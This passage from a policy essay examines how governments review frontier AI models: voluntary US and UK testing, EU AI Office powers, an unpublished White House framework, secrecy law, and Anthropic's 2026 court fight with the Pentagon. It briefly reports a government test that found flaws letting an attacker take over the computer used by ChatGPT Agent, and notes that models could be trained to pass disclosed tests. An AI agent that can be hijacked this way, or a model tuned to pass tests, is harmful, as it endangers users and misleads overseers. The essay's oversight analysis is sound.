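The remaining arrangements are mostly voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with developers. It signed the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models by agreement. Neither can stop a release or force a developer to hand over a model.

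Voluntary testing can still be useful. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the computer the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had good reason to cooperate because the flaws endangered its own customers. Voluntary cooperation is less certain when a finding would delay a profitable release, and the public is less likely to learn the outcome.

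The EU's AI Office has much more power. It can demand documents and information about any general-purpose model on the EU market. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model through an API or the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. The European Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But these powers depend largely on a model being on the market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

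| | Must the developer take part? | What officials can see | What they can do about a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | What the developer agrees to share | Advise |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | What the developer agrees to share | Advise |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for models on the EU market | Documents and the model itself | Require changes, restrict or withdraw the model |
| White House framework | No | Not published | Not published |

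California's confidential filings on internal use, described earlier, add a compulsory channel at state level, but the developer writes the summaries.

### The unpublished White House framework

The last row of the table concerns a framework for reviewing powerful models before their release. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and officials finished it on 1 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed it to selected technology companies in August but did not publish it. They mostly left out smaller companies and open-source developers. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led more than 25 organisations from the left and the right in asking the White House to publish the framework.

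The coalition argues that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because they can prepare for the review while smaller ones have to guess what it involves. Secrecy also makes the review less useful to the public. If a company announces that the government reviewed its model, outsiders can't tell whether officials spent a month trying to break it or only read a summary.

A government can have good reasons to hide parts of such a framework. If the framework describes the tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign governments could learn what American officials are able to detect. But these reasons don't justify hiding which models qualify, how long a review takes or who makes the decision. Showing the document to large developers also weakens the case for secrecy, unless officials removed the tests first, because those developers are the ones being tested.

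A task force that Trump announced on 4 October, the Super Intelligence Force, is now partly responsible for the government's dealings with developers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, it answers to the president and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role. Counting from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027. As far as is publicly known, the task force has not published any findings.

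Clayton's stated priority may affect how he responds to bad news. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that being first would help the country deal with the other risks. An official who believes this might still stop a dangerous model, but like the company, he has a reason to hope the danger is exaggerated.

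Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which would give the US government a closer look at this work (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such reports would cover models that a company uses only internally, which a pre-release review misses. They could also include the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study of its research speed. The risk of helping rivals is a weak reason to withhold such evidence from a government, though it is a fair reason to withhold it from the public.

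### How well agencies keep secrets

Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The company can't sue her under that act, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's information.

Agencies can also refuse public requests for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure. For decades, if an agency had compelled a company to provide information, courts generally let it withhold that information only if it showed that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how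 much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

This matters for the bare verdict of a safety test, which may not be a trade secret. Under the old test an agency might have had to release it. Under *Argus Leader*, the developer's habit of keeping such results private and an official's promise may be enough to withhold it. (A 2016 amendment also requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure, and courts differ on how much this adds.)

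After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the passenger group Flyers Rights asked the Federal Aviation Administration for the documents behind its decision to let the aircraft fly again, so that independent experts could check them. In 2023 a federal appeals court, relying on *Argus Leader*, let the agency withhold Boeing's technical information. Passengers therefore had to trust the judgement of an agency that had earlier let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work and had missed the flaw behind the crashes.

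Confidentiality makes it harder to notice regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on a company for access and information may avoid antagonising it. METR admits it sometimes did this.

Staff also move between agencies and companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that she took secrets with her, and agencies need people who understand the technology. But the Trade Secrets Act is written for current federal employees, so it may not cover what someone reveals after leaving. If it doesn't, the companies would have to rely on ordinary trade-secret law, and xAI's experience shows how hard it can be to prove that a new employer used a secret.

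Governments also lose information to hackers. In 2015 the US government found that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A more relevant case involves the National Security Agency, which reportedly knew about a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying without telling Microsoft. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later criminals or hostile agents used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users hadn't installed it. Officials who collect the most dangerous outputs of every frontier model would create a similar target.

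An agency can reduce this risk by collecting less information. If its specialists examine the model's answers on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, a theft from the agency reveals much less. They could examine the model's architecture the same way.

### Secret patents and secrecy orders

Governments have also kept inventors' own knowledge secret. In 1934, more than four years before physicists discovered nuclear fission, Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction. He understood that it might lead to a bomb and wanted to keep the idea from Germany. Patents were normally published, but Britain could keep one secret if the inventor assigned it to the military. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, and the public could not read it until 1949.

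The Manhattan Project used patents for control on a larger scale. Its officials secretly filed roughly 2,000 applications, largely to prevent any company or scientist from claiming ownership of nuclear technology after the war. Congress then banned patents on nuclear weapons in 1946. US law also treats information about the design of these weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen, but no comparable rule covers AI.

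The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 still applies to patent applications in every field. The process works as follows:

1. The patent office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies.
2. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the danger continues.
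4. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison. One who obeys can claim compensation.

At the end of the 2018 fiscal year, 5,792 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and by 2022 there were just over 6,000. The best-known disputes concern encryption. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. It lifted both orders within months, after protests.

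No secrecy order on a frontier training method is publicly known, although one could exist in secret. The act applies to very little of what frontier developers do, because screening begins with a patent application. A developer that keeps its method as a trade secret never shows it to the patent office, so the method stays hidden from defence agencies as well as from the public. The risk of a secrecy order is one more reason not to apply for a patent, though probably a small one compared with the problems of proof and delay.

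### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The main American dispute over trust between a developer and the government began over a contract. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models through partner platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. Throughout this period, the terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these terms technically or see how the military used its models.

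In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

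Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a war, and objected to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later he emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

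Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
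| Did Anthropic deserve a hearing first? | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Result | Government-wide ban and broad boycott unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work lawful |

Judge Rita Lin, who also heard xAI's trade-secret case, wrote the California ruling. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and Anthropic had presented undisputed evidence that it can't change or shut down a model once the military has it. The government's only concern specific to Anthropic was "trust". Lin held that the government could choose another supplier but could not punish a company so broadly for its criticism.

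The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk if it enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review adds that a software supplier could receive the label merely because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

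The courts' views of the technology conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic can't alter a copy of Claude that the military already holds, but it could train the next version to refuse more. The Pentagon can test each new version before using it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why that wouldn't be enough. Testing might not reveal every hidden behaviour, though. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Much like the public, the Pentagon depended on a model whose training it couldn't fully inspect.

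The strongest argument for the Pentagon is about who should decide. The elected government answers for how the country fights, and a commander can't plan around software that may refuse a lawful order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by switching to another supplier, as Amodei had offered to help it do, without barring contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

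The timing also counts against the Pentagon, because Hegseth announced the designation four days before he formally made it. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court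 has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What developers fear from the government

The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about secrets Anthropic had disclosed, but it gives other developers a reason to be careful about what they tell officials. Amodei had told the Pentagon privately where he thought his model was unsafe, which is the kind of disclosure a confidential channel is meant for. In his memo, Michael then counted Anthropic's insistence on limits as raising the risk. Officials were reacting to the limits rather than the warning, but a company that expects conflict with officials may prefer not to put such a warning in writing.

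A developer and a government can evidently cooperate on one subject while in dispute over another. In April, while the lawsuits were under way, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model before giving it to anyone outside the company, and gave government partners access.

A developer may also fear that officials will take its technology. Officials who receive confidential reports would know which companies have something worth taking. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authorisation from Congress. The ruling would not prevent a seizure that Congress had authorised. The Defense Production Act already lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers', although courts have not decided whether the government could use the Act to force a company to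 supply a model without safeguards.

Partisan use is harder for courts to prevent. An administration could delay one company's release over a risk that it overlooks in a competitor's, and if the evidence is confidential, nobody outside can compare the two decisions. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael, who called Anthropic hostile, now sits on Clayton's task force. He also oversees Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel on future weapons whose leaders include Elon Musk. Musk's company xAI competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone has misused a secret, but a developer reporting to the government may be reporting to people who work closely with a rival.

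### What citizens fear from a partnership

Citizens may worry instead that officials and developers will cooperate too closely. After the attacks of September 2001, American telephone companies secretly helped the NSA collect communications without warrants. Confidentiality protected both the companies and the agency from challenges by the people whose communications were collected, until the press revealed the programme in 2005. Customers then sued, but Congress gave the companies immunity in 2008.

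Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel that Hegseth set up on 30 September 2026, has raised similar concerns on a smaller scale. Three watchdog groups sued in November, claiming that it breaks a law requiring federal advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon thought an order to preserve the panel's records was unnecessary because it had already promised to keep them. Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued the order anyway on 23 November. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that she described the promise as a request to trust without verification. She has not yet decided whether the panel is breaking the law.

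Congress could oversee such partnerships in confidence, as its intelligence committees do with spy agencies. But Defense Daily also reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to work with the White House on handling the request. The directive would cover a developer that sells to the government, so the administration would learn of questions about its own conduct before Congress got answers.

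Some of this secrecy could end automatically. A secrecy order on an invention lapses unless officials renew it, and a law could treat developers' confidential reports the same way, with a court or an inspector general reviewing each renewal. In the earlier model, a training method keeps only about 3% of its usefulness after five years (e^(−0.7×5)), so publishing most reports by then would do developers little harm. Officials could keep withholding a model's weapon instructions, which stay dangerous much longer, while the public learned what the company had told officials and what officials did about it.
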